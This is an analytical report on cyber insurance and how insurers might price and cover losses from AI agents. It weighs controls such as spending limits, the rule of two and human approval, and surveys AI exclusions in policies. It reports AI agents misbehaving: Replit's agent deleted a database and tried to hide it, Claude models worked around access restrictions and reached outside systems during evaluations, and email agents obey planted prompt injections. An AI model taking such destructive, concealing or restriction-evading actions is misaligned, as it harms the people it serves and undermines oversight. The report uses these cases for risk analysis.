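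Prices also affect loss ratios. Suppose two insurers cover identical companies with expected claims of $6,000 each. If one charges $12,000 and the other $20,000, their expected loss ratios are 50% and 30%, though the second insurer's customers are no safer. Trout and colleagues say the gap narrowed after 2020 because premiums went up. Lower policy limits also reduce an insurer's losses without making its customers safer. An insurer with a $1 million limit pays at most $1 million for a $4 million attack, so it is less exposed to disasters than a rival with a $5 million limit, but the victim loses just as much.

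The insurers may also have had different customers. An insurer that mostly covers small accountancy firms will have different claims from one that covers hospitals, and one that screens applicants well can have fewer claims without improving anybody's security. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that better selection could cut 16% from cyber insurers' loss ratios. This would help insurers, but they would achieve it by refusing riskier applicants, like the careless firms in the table.

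Trout and colleagues point out that Corvus and Beazley, which help customers prevent losses, also report low loss ratios. Corvus announced a loss ratio of 36% in 2023. This evidence is a little more persuasive because it concerns named insurers with a known approach. Data that followed the same insurers for several years and counted claims per customer, not per dollar of premium, would be better still. If an insurer's existing customers had fewer break-ins after it introduced a requirement, and similar customers of other insurers did not, the requirement would be the most likely reason.

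### The German figures

Trout and colleagues also cite what they call a survey of German businesses, in which insured companies' losses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Their source, Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), does not describe a survey that compared the two. It compares the 70%, which comes from insurance industry figures, with the growth in the economic impact of cybercrime. A footnote in the report links to charts from Bitkom, the German digital industry association.

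Bitkom's loss estimates cover much more than cyber insurers pay for. Bitkom (2024) put German companies' annual losses from data theft, industrial espionage and sabotage at €266.6 billion. That included €39.2 billion in sales lost to imitation products and €14.8 billion from patent infringement, which an ordinary cyber policy probably wouldn't cover. The estimates come from company surveys, the latest of which sampled 1,002 firms with at least ten employees (Bitkom, *Wirtschaftsschutz 2025*, 2025). The survey is meant to represent all such firms, so its totals include both insured and uninsured companies.

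German cyber insurers paid out €180 million in 2023, according to *Mehr Cyberschäden durch verschärfte IT-Bedrohungslage* (2024), an article quoting the head of the German insurers' association. Bitkom's total for that year was €205.9 billion, more than a thousand times as much. Around half of German industrial companies and knowledge-intensive service firms have cyber cover, according to heise online's *Protection against attacks*, so low demand for insurance can't explain the whole gap. Most of what Bitkom counts must be losses that insurers don't pay for.

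The choice of years also matters a great deal. Insurers' payouts rose by almost 50% in 2023, while Bitkom's total rose by less than 2%. Concluding from that year alone that insured companies were doing much worse than everyone else would be just as unsafe, because payouts also rise when insurers gain customers.

Even if the measures matched, insured companies might have done better for reasons unrelated to their insurers. An Allianz Commercial executive says in the report that companies which buy cyber insurance tend to be aware of the risk and more willing to spend on security. That would explain why their losses are lower, and could explain why their losses grow more slowly if they keep improving their defences faster than other companies do. When insurers refuse applicants with weak security, the average insured company gets safer even if no company improves.

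Allianz Commercial's own claims are more useful evidence. In the first half of 2025, its customers reported about as many incidents as a year earlier, but the average severity of claims fell by more than half and the number of claims above €1 million fell by around 30%. One would expect this pattern if customers had become better at containing attacks. Allianz Commercial credits larger companies' investment in security, detection and response, and says that insurers require many of the precautions their customers take. But half a year is a short time for measuring large claims, and a few big attacks could change these figures considerably.

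### Advice and help after the sale

Insurers can also make customers safer while a policy is in force. Coalition runs decoy computers that attract hackers, to learn their methods and warn customers, according to Pain and Romanosky's report. In March 2024 insurers warned policyholders about a flaw in Citrix software and told them to install the fix. Such a warning can prevent an attack only if the customer acts on it.

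In a recent survey, 32.5% of respondents didn't know of any free risk management services in their policy. Some companies don't want to make changes that disrupt their work, and others worry that what they tell the insurer will raise their premium or reduce their cover. Woods and Moore found one insurer that offered customers online security training and monitored how often they used it. The underwriter thought usage was a good way to judge a company's culture, but the training wasn't a condition of cover.

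There is some good evidence that insurance did not make companies careless. Ning reports that companies in the broker's records did not become riskier after buying insurance, judged by either their security scores or their chance of an incident. This may be because they still bear a large part of any loss. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of 28% for the share of the loss that insurance covers in the average breach, while Pain and Romanosky put it at close to 70% for small and medium-sized companies. Even at 70%, a company with a $500,000 loss has to pay $150,000 itself.

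The help that insurers arrange after an attack has wider support. All nine underwriters in Woods and Moore's study thought it reduced losses. Allianz Commercial says early detection and response can cut the cost of a claim by a factor of 1,000. In its example, an attack on a manufacturer with 2,000 employees costs about €20,000 if the company catches the attackers before they gain administrator access, but about €20 million if the attackers encrypt everything. The example illustrates how much speed can matter, but it doesn't measure how much insurers' help reduces losses. The company also has to notice the attack before anyone can help.

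Woods and Moore explain why insurers prefer this kind of help to prevention. An insurer can see what a quick response saves, but it can't easily see the attacks that a control prevented. Its interests can still differ from the customer's. For example, a public statement about a breach might persuade a regulator to reduce a fine the insurer would have to pay, but damage the customer's reputation, which the policy doesn't cover. Pain and Romanosky add that insurers often choose response firms more for their price than their skill.

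### Ransoms and everyone else's losses

A good result for the insurer and its customer can be worst for others when criminals demand a ransom. Suppose criminals lock the online retailer's systems and demand $300,000, and restoring everything from backups would cost $800,000 in lost sales and repairs. If the policy covers both the ransom and those losses, paying the ransom saves the insurer $500,000 and gets the retailer back to work sooner. But the criminals then have $300,000 to spend on attacking other companies, most of which probably have a different insurer or none.

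Insurers can also help victims avoid paying. In one of the cases from Resilience, an insurer put a medium-sized public body in touch with investigators and lawyers after a ransomware attack. The public body recovered without paying, and the help shortened the disruption. The policy's terms matter too. Almost half of the policies that Romanosky and colleagues studied excluded losses from extortion or ransom. But insurers wrote many of them before ransomware became common, and many of the Lloyd's underwriters were updating theirs.

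Insured victims could pay larger ransoms than uninsured ones even if insurance didn't raise ransoms, because larger companies are more likely to have insurance and criminals can demand more from them whether they have it or not. A fair comparison would use victims of similar size with similar backups, and would include those who paid nothing.

Insurers also reach too few companies to have a large effect on total losses. Pain and Romanosky estimate that around 10% of the world's small and medium-sized companies have cyber insurance. If insured companies faced the same risk as uninsured ones, and insurers halved their break-ins, total break-ins among small and medium-sized companies would fall by 5%. If criminals replaced three-quarters of the prevented break-ins with break-ins at uninsured companies, as in the last row of the table, the total would fall by just over 1%.

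## Whether known controls address what goes wrong with AI agents

MFA, patching and most other controls that cyber insurers ask about are meant to keep intruders out. An AI agent is already inside the company's systems, using access the company gave it, and it can cause losses without an intruder. An insurer that wants to price the risk of agents from their controls needs controls that address the ways agents fail.

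### Four ways an agent can cause a loss

The failures can be sorted by what the company allowed the agent to do. An intruder may misuse the agent's access, or hostile content may mislead the agent into misusing it. The agent may also make a mistake while doing something it had permission to do, or it may work around a restriction.

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost $6.3 billion in October 2026 to thieves who misused one of its own AI tools during the attack. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thieves spent five months getting into employees' computers. They then used a hijacked computer and the AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets, and nine days later they emptied the wallets with stolen credentials. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor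 for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), but North Korea denies the accusation. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. Ordinary cyber controls therefore still matter for this kind of failure, though they may not be enough. Binance detected the first infection in June and replaced the computer, but by then the thieves had learned which colleagues to target next.

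An attacker can get hostile content to an agent without breaking in, because the agent reads outside content as part of its job. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical email assistant that obeys an instruction, planted in a spam message, to forward the contents of the inbox to the attacker. Meta calls this weakness, prompt injection, "fundamental" and "unsolved" in all language models. The forged courier emails that cost the online retailer $60,000 were a simpler form of hostile content. They contained false facts but no instructions, so software that looks for planted instructions would have let them through.

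In the best-known mistake by an AI agent, the coding platform Replit's agent destroyed all the data in a customer's database in 2025 and then tried to cover it up (Kenneally, 2025, *Artificial Insurance*). Air Canada's chatbot made a much smaller mistake when it invented a refund policy. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, points out that AI can cause harm in this way while working exactly as designed and without anyone acting maliciously.

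Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes workarounds in which Claude got past a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or evaded limits on its web-fetching tool. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. That looks more like a mistake than a workaround, since Claude only had to submit a form.

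Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had set the exercise on a simulated network, with live internet access. An underwriter shouldn't apply this rate to a refund agent, because the task was hacking and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

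It can be hard to tell a mistake from a workaround, because an agent may have access to do something it has no authority to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, describes a hypothetical agent that pays invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The payment system accepts the supplier and the amount, so the agent renews the subscription, although nobody had authorized it to commit the company to a new contract. An insurer reading the agent's list of permissions would not have found the problem.

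### Kenneally's 357 incidents

Kenneally has since reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 to judge whether any standard cyber control that insurers ask about would have prevented or materially reduced the harm. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports her finding that no such control applied in 329 of them, or 92%. In the other 28, controls would have helped partly but would not have fully prevented the incident.

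Her explanation is that cyber controls address a different problem. MFA establishes who is logging in, patching fixes known flaws, and endpoint software looks for malicious activity. None of them can establish that an authorised AI system's decision is accurate or within the system's authority. For example, a lawyer can file a citation that an AI system made up, with no security breach involved. Her 2025 paper had reached a similar conclusion. It compared 11 cyber controls with 15 categories of AI threat and estimated an average gap of about 78%, based on expert judgement rather than incidents.

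There are several reasons not to rely on the 92%. Kenneally did the coding, and her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, so it benefits if underwriters decide that their present questions don't work. Another coder might have been more generous. Kenneally's 2025 paper lists privileged access management, which restricts powerful accounts, among the existing controls that insurers should strengthen for AI. This control would arguably have helped, at least partly, in a case like Replit's.

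The incidents also include discrimination, influence campaigns and harmful answers from chatbots, many of which involve no deployed agent. Suppose 60 of the 357 incidents involved a deployed agent (60 is an invented number). If those 60 included all 28 incidents where controls could partly help, 53% of the agent incidents would have no applicable control. If they included none of the 28, the share would be 100%. The published totals are not enough to determine which figure is closer to the true share.

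Incident databases also miss the attacks that controls prevented. If more than nine in ten companies have MFA, most of the incidents that MFA could stop never happen, and most of the remaining incidents are ones it couldn't have stopped. Counting only the remaining incidents therefore understates the usefulness of any widespread control.

The count is still decent evidence that a cyber questionnaire covers only a small part of what goes wrong with AI in general. But the count doesn't test controls designed for agents, which an underwriter of agents would ask about.

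### Seven controls for agents

| Control | Failures it addresses | What it mostly lowers | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | All four, if something outside the agent enforces them | Severity | Yes, from the list of access rights and a test |
| Spending and rate limits | All four, for payments and other countable actions | Severity | Yes, from the payment system |
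| Rule of two | Hostile content | Frequency | Partly, because its terms need judgement |
| Human approval | All four, if the reviewer is paying attention | Frequency | The step is easy to check, the attention is not |
| Rollback | Deletions and bad edits, but not leaks | Severity | Yes, by watching a restoration |
| Filters | Mostly hostile content | Frequency | Yes, by testing, until attackers adapt |
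| Logging | All four, after they have started | Severity | Yes, from a sample of the logs |

OpenAI's guide and Meta's rule are advice from companies that build agents, and neither reports a trial comparing losses with and without a control. OpenAI also has an interest in who is held responsible, and in its guide it tells deployers that they remain responsible for the outcome. Most of the advice is still sound engineering, and some incidents from 2026 give a rough idea of which controls work in practice.

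### Permissions and spending limits

OpenAI suggests working out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst thing it can finish before an independent person or system has to make another decision. An insurer would want to know this because it is a good guide to the largest loss.

Suppose the refund agent pays out about $8,000 on an ordinary day, and the retailer has its payment company block all refunds beyond $12,000 a day. The disaster over a three-day weekend, which would have cost $500,000, can now cost at most $36,000. If it still has a 2% chance of happening each year, its expected yearly cost falls from $10,000 to $720. The agent's twenty small mistakes a year still cost $6,000, because a daily limit doesn't prevent them.

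The limit has to be in the payment system. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and considers instructions alone a weak defence because an attacker who misleads the agent can get it to ignore them. In the Binance case, thieves took 233 million units of one cryptocurrency from five wallets in four minutes. Hardly any security team could react that fast, so an automatic limit on withdrawals would have been a better defence. A limit on the AI tool wouldn't have been enough, because the thieves made the withdrawals with stolen credentials.

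Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides some evidence on whether such barriers hold. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations.

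Results were better in Anthropic's own sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run without touching anything else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors reviewed recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of that sandbox to reach external resources. The monitors did find that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these compromised outside systems.

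The barriers seem to have worked when someone had set them up properly. That is evidence for the control, but it doesn't justify relying on self-attestation. At the start of 2026, Anthropic could have signed a form in good faith saying that those evaluations had no internet access. An underwriter should ask the retailer to try a refund above the limit and show that the payment system rejects it.

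Both organisations responded to these problems by removing access. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. They apparently didn't think better instructions would be enough. A company that sells through its website can't fully do the same, because its agent has to deal with strangers.

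### The rule of two

Meta's rule is a way of deciding which permissions are dangerous together. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's email assistant has all three, so the spam message works. It becomes much safer if it reads mail only from trusted senders, or has no private data, or can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them.

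The refund agent has all three as well. It reads whatever customers write, looks at their orders and pays out money. The retailer can't limit it to trustworthy customers, and the agent can't judge a claim without seeing the order. Under Meta's rule, a person should therefore approve the refunds. If each of the 100,000 requests takes two minutes to check, that is about 3,300 hours a year, or $83,000 at $25 an hour. This is about five times the agent's expected losses of $16,000, so the retailer will probably require approval only for refunds above some amount.

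Meta says the rule of two doesn't address agents' own mistakes. One of its examples is an internal coding agent that can reach and change production systems but reads only material from trusted authors. That agent satisfies the rule because it has only two of the three properties, but it could still delete a live database, as Replit's agent did. An insurer that gave a large discount for following the rule would be rewarding protection against only one of the four failures.

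A yes on a form would also be hard to interpret. Meta's travel assistant needs limits even on which web addresses it visits, because requesting a page is a form of outside communication. A retailer might not count reading a web page as communication. Meta also lets an agent's configuration change during a session. For example, the agent can lose the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to private systems. An outsider would have to check that this switch works and that the agent can't reverse it.

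### Approvals that become routine

Human approval can in principle stop every kind of failure, because the reviewer doesn't need to know whether an intruder, a forged email or a bad guess by the agent produced the request. But it doesn't work if the reviewer fails to check the request properly, as in Meta's example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

The retailer's approval step costs $8,000 a year in staff time. At $25 an hour and two minutes a check, that pays for 9,600 checks, or about one request in ten. If the agent's twenty wrong refunds are spread evenly, the clerk will see about two of them a year. A clerk who has approved 4,000 correct refunds in a row is unlikely to study the next one carefully. Checking only the largest refunds helps, because there are fewer of them and mistakes on them cost more.

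OpenAI advises showing reviewers an action's proposed effect (what it will change and where it will go) as well as the name of the service. "Pay $900 to a card that has never been used in this shop" gives a clerk a reason to pause that "Allow payment tool?" does not. Approval also comes too late for some harms. If the agent has already read a medical record it had no reason to open, blocking the email it drafts afterwards doesn't undo that.

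An underwriter can see from the payment log that a person approves refunds, but not how well they do it. Approval times would help, since a clerk who approves a refund in two seconds hasn't read the request. A better check would be for the insurer to add 50 obviously fraudulent refund requests to the queue over a few months, with payment disabled for those requests, and count how many the clerk rejects. Xu and colleagues calculated that reviews could cut the worst losses by 72%, but they assumed how much loss a review prevents, which a test like this would measure.

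Requiring too many approvals can also increase risk. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult may drive users to less governed alternatives. An employee who is tired of clicking "approve" may start using an agent that the company, and therefore its insurer, does not know about.

### Undoing, filtering and recording

Rollback restores things to how they were before the agent acted. If a company has a recent backup that the agent can't reach, it loses some hours of work when the agent deletes a database, instead of the whole database. An insurer can check this cheaply by asking the company to do a timed restore of last night's backup. Rollback does nothing for a leak, because a stranger who has seen a customer's address still knows it, and it only partly works for stolen money. By 3 November, five days after the Binance theft, around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets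 had been frozen or intercepted, according to Constantin. That is about 45% of the total, which leaves a loss of more than $3 billion.

Filters are meant to identify problems before they happen. Anthropic now runs one that checks for models aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the filter detects this behaviour, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a good design because an alert alone would come after the damage.

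If a filter for the refund agent caught 99% of fraudulent messages and wrongly blocked 1% of honest ones, then among 100,000 requests that included 100 attacks, it would stop 99 attacks and block 999 honest customers. Attackers can also keep trying. One who sent 100 different messages, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter. Real attackers probably do better because they learn from their failures. The daily refund limit doesn't weaken as they learn. OpenAI would use a second model to flag doubtful cases, but never as the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

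Logs don't prevent failures by themselves, but they can shorten a failure if somebody reads them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. In August 2026 it identified that set, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and the search found no other case of similar severity.

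Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, even though it had kept the records and has far more money and expertise than a retailer. Suppose an update raises the refund agent's failure rate to 20 in 10,000, which costs the retailer $60,000 a year. The loss is about $1,150 if somebody notices within a week, but $35,000 if it takes seven months. Underwriters should therefore ask how soon anybody reads the logs, as well as whether they exist.

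The company also has to be able to stop the agent, which means both ending its task and cancelling its access credentials. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave the credentials valid elsewhere, and that cancelling them doesn't stop work already under way. An insurer could ask for a drill in which staff pretend the agent is paying fraudsters and time how long they take to shut it down completely.

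### Least privilege compared with MFA

Least privilege is probably the most promising of the familiar cyber controls for agents, because it limits the damage whatever the cause, while MFA addresses only one.

In Google's study, extra login checks stopped 76% of targeted attacks. If MFA stops the same share of the retailer's large losses that begin with an intruder, and each of the four failures causes a quarter of those large losses, MFA cuts the total by 19%. If intruders cause only a tenth of the losses, it cuts the total by under 8%. In either case, the daily refund limit reduces a $500,000 loss to $36,000, a cut of about 93%. Nobody yet knows how agents' losses divide between the four failures, so an insurer can price the limit with much more confidence than MFA.

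Least privilege also limits how much an agent can leak. An agent that can open only the order of the customer it is talking to can leak the details of about 820 customers over a three-day weekend, while one that can search the whole database could leak every customer's details in a single message.

An underwriter can read an agent's permissions from a configuration file or the settings of the systems it uses. Underwriters can partly check MFA in the same way, through reports from Google and Microsoft, but a firm with 1,000 employees has 1,000 accounts to protect, while the retailer's agent may have only one. Agents are no longer easier to check if the company doesn't know how many it has, which seems to be common. Reading the configurations of known agents wouldn't reveal one that someone in marketing had recently connected to the customer list.

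Marsh McLennan's signal strength of 2.92 for managing administrators' rights on employees' computers is the closest thing to claims evidence for least privilege. It is a reason to be optimistic about agents, but it does not justify a premium discount.

An agent also needs access to be useful. In December the retailer's legitimate refunds might reach $20,000 a day, and the $12,000 daily limit would leave thousands of customers waiting. If the retailer raises the limit to $30,000, it could lose up to $90,000 over a long weekend. If it forgets to lower the limit in January, the insurer is covering two and a half times the loss it priced. OpenAI suggests temporary permissions that expire automatically, which would solve this particular problem.

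Permissions that are fairly safe separately can also create risk in combination. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and send messages could leak private data. An agent with ten tools has 45 pairs to check and one with twenty has 190, before counting longer chains. OpenAI wants companies to test combinations as a standard part of security and to review them again when a supplier updates a tool, because a connector that could only read may gain the ability to write. An insurer would most likely receive only a simple list of permissions, so the underwriter would have to work out which combinations are risky.

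Agents can cause some harms with hardly any permissions, as Air Canada's chatbot did just by talking to a customer. In Kenneally's count, harmful outputs were a small share of all incidents but a disproportionately large share of the most severe ones. Least privilege does little to stop an agent from giving dangerous advice when giving advice is its job, so an insurer would have to test the agent's answers.

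### The missing claims data

No public dataset seems to link agents' controls to paid claims. Claims Journal reported in August 2026 that insurers had relatively little claims data on losses caused by AI. In the same article, Romanosky said that developers were still discovering what security controls they needed to contain autonomous models. A month earlier, Trout and colleagues listed a shared database of AI incidents among the things insurers still had to build. An individual insurer may have private records, but the policies are too new for it to have many claims.

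Underwriters may be overestimating how well their policyholders manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed it adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is only weak evidence of this. Judging controls has also been difficult in cyber insurance, where Kenneally observes that insurers and the security industry have failed to agree on which controls work after at least ten years of trying.

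A useful dataset would record what each insured agent could do on the day of a loss, because the permissions on the application form may be months out of date. It would also record the size of every loss, which Marsh McLennan's signal strength does not account for. If refund limits reduced every $500,000 loss to $36,000, retailers with and without the limits would still make the same number of claims, as long as the deductible was small. The signal strength would then be 1, wrongly suggesting that one of the best available controls had no effect.

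If a control cuts the risk of a rare loss from 2% to 1% a year, an insurer would need to observe about 2,300 comparable agents with the control and 2,300 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Small mistakes are much easier to study. A hundred retailers with twenty wrong refunds each would produce 2,000 failures in a year, enough to compare several filters or approval thresholds. An insurer could start making those comparisons now, though a filter that halves the number of $300 mistakes may do nothing to prevent a $500,000 one.

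## Which agent losses insurers cover and which harms never reach them

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent a loss it will never pay for. If the retailer's refund agent leaks customer data and the policy doesn't cover the leak, the insurer loses nothing, however poor the retailer's controls were.

Suppose a customer asks the agent for an old receipt, and the agent replies with a file containing the names, addresses and orders of 20,000 other customers. Nobody broke in, and the retailer had given the agent permission to read orders and send email. The retailer spends $120,000 on investigators, lawyers and letters to customers. It pays $250,000 to settle a lawsuit and loses $130,000 in profit as shoppers go elsewhere. Customers lose a further $200,000 that they never recover, mainly to fraudsters whom nobody can link to the leak. (These figures are invented too.)

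### One leak and three policies

The retailer would probably claim on its cyber policy first. But most cyber policies are written for a particular security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data, as Claims Journal reported in August 2026. The retailer deliberately gave the agent the access it used, so if the policy covers only unauthorised access, the insurer can argue that there was none. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases are those with "no conventional attacker".

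The policy's privacy wording may allow the claim. Chubb, a large insurer, lists a "privacy event" separately from a network security failure among the incidents that may trigger a cyber policy in its buyer's guide, *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*. If the retailer's policy covers privacy events without requiring a break-in, the leak should qualify. The definition of "user" could still prevent coverage. According to CSIS, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check that definition, because one limited to employees and contractors might leave out an agent.

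Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, covers mistakes in the services a company provides. Technology companies buy a version of it, so the agent's vendor may well have a policy, but a shop that sells kettles may not. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, says that some insurers are now declining to cover AI outputs under these policies or excluding AI errors.

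General liability insurance covers injuries to people, damage to property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes some invasions of privacy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks privacy claims over biometric technology may trigger this last coverage. The retailer's customers could likewise argue that the agent published their private details, even though it sent them to only one person. But many general liability policies exclude digital losses, because insurers began moving those to cyber policies in the 2000s.

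| Policy | What it might pay | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The $120,000 response and the $250,000 settlement | No unauthorised access, or the agent is not a "user" |
| Professional liability | The $250,000 settlement | The retailer has no such policy, or it excludes AI errors |
| General liability | The $250,000 settlement | One email is not publication, or an exclusion applies |

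None of them is likely to pay the $130,000 in lost profit, since cover for lost business normally requires systems to stop working.

Fenwick points out that coverage usually depends on the legal claim rather than the technology. Customers who sue over the same email could allege a privacy breach or negligent service, and their lawyers' choice may determine which insurer has to respond. To value a control, an underwriter therefore has to guess both how often a failure will happen and how lawyers will describe it.

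### Cover that nobody priced

Until recently, few policies mentioned AI. If an agent caused a loss that fell under a policy's general terms, the insurer had to pay, even though it hadn't charged for the risk or asked about the agent. This is called silent coverage, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. The exact figure is hard to trust, because they also say that many insurers' portfolio managers probably don't know how much AI risk they carry. But the broader claim is consistent with a warning from Tom Hughes, director of underwriting at the International Underwriting Association, that common clauses in cyber policies may cover AI risks unintentionally (Insurance Times, 2026).

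Under silent coverage, an insurer has a reason to prevent agent losses but no means of doing so. It can't offer a customer a discount for limiting the refunds an agent can issue if it doesn't know the agent exists. If an agent leaks data and the insurer's staff record the claim as an ordinary privacy loss, the insurer may not learn much from the claim either.

About twenty years ago, insurers found that they were paying for data breaches under ordinary property and liability policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, recalls that they responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies, and thinks the same is happening faster with AI.

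### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that most American insurers use as a basis for general liability policies. Since January 2026 it has offered optional exclusions for generative AI, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out:

- Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
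- Form CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- Form CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from products a company has sold or work it has finished.

Either of the first two exclusions would bar the retailer's claim under its general liability policy. ISO defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, which covers simple chatbots as well as agents. For the exclusion to apply, the loss only has to arise out of the AI. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes describes a builder who uses AI for a single estimate and could have a later claim on that project excluded. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

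Some insurers go further. W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of pension funds. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), presented to a Lloyd's Market Association forum, includes a specimen of this kind of wording. The specimen excludes claims over any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". It specifically lists promises made by a chatbot, so it would exclude a case like Air Canada's. It also lists inadequate AI procedures or training, so an insurer using this wording has no reason to assess the quality of those procedures.

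The wording of AI exclusions varies a good deal. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a real policy whose exclusion is limited to the policyholder's own use of generative AI but applies to any claim "in any way involving" that use. The firm reminds policyholders that they can negotiate such clauses.

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. These are state filings, so one insurer that filed a form in 40 states could account for 40 of them. The count also leaves out specialist insurers that don't have to file their forms with states in the same way. It therefore doesn't show how many companies have lost cover.

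Filing a form also doesn't commit an insurer to using it. AIG filed an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, the American association of independent insurance agents, calls such a form a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter might apply only to risky customers. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* says that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies.

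Regulators have done little to stop these exclusions. CSIS puts the share of requests approved at more than 80%, while the Big “I” article cites a count by Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, of just over 41% approved and less than 1% refused. Insuraviews may have included filings still awaiting a decision, in which case regulators had approved nearly all of those they had decided. Their reasons for refusing exclusions included overly broad language and missing definitions of generative AI.

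### Why cyber policies are different

Cyber insurers seem to be mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, rather than adding exclusions, based on Reuters interviews with executives at major companies in August 2026. QBE said its cyber policies still cover the losses if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said customers want AI risks included in their broad cyber policies, and that it is developing new cover.

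This is compatible with the thousands of filings, because 3,955 of the 4,078 records concern general liability, umbrella, small-business package, and errors and omissions policies. Competition probably helps too, since a company that buys cyber insurance because it worries about technology won't want a policy that excludes AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions may make a policy less attractive.

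The retailer still has a fairly good chance of cover for the leaked file. Its chances are worse if an agent gives dangerous advice, because cyber policies generally don't pay for physical injuries, and CG 40 47 removes them from the policy that normally would. Harmful outputs were overrepresented among the most severe incidents in Kenneally's count, so insurers may be withdrawing cover for some of the harms where their pressure would be most useful.

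Some cyber insurers are also discussing a narrower exclusion for losses that occur when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. They might classify such a loss as a non-cyber event. The agent that renewed a software subscription without authority is an example. No court has settled how this wording applies, and an insurer's assurances to a reporter won't bind it when someone files a claim.

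### Policies that name AI

In affirmative coverage, insurers name the risk in the policy and set a price for it. They sell this coverage as an addition to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses, or as a separate policy.

| Product | What triggers payment | Would it cover the leaked file? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A model's measured performance falls below an agreed level | Probably not |
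| Armilla | Underperformance, false answers or breaches of regulations | Perhaps, as a breach of regulations |
| Testudo | A lawsuit over the customer's use of generative AI | Probably the lawsuit |
| AIUC | Agent failures, including data leaks in the ElevenLabs policy | Yes, under wording like ElevenLabs's |
| AXA XL addition to cyber policies | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights or breaches of the EU's AI Act | No, if the retailer rents its model |

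The triggers come mainly from CSIS, and the last column is an inference from them, so a real policy could differ.

Munich Re's approach is the easiest to connect to measured behaviour, because the insurer and customer agree on an error rate and the policy pays if the model exceeds it. If they agree on 2 wrong refunds per 10,000 requests, the agent would have to make more than 20 errors in 100,000 requests before Munich Re paid anything. One catastrophic email would hardly change that rate, so this kind of cover gives an insurer little reason to worry about rare mistakes, though it has a strong reason to test for frequent ones.

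AXA XL's addition covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not users of services such as ChatGPT. CSIS notes that this leaves out the customers most likely to need it. An underwriter can check how a company trained and tested its own model, but a retailer that rents a model can't supply that information.

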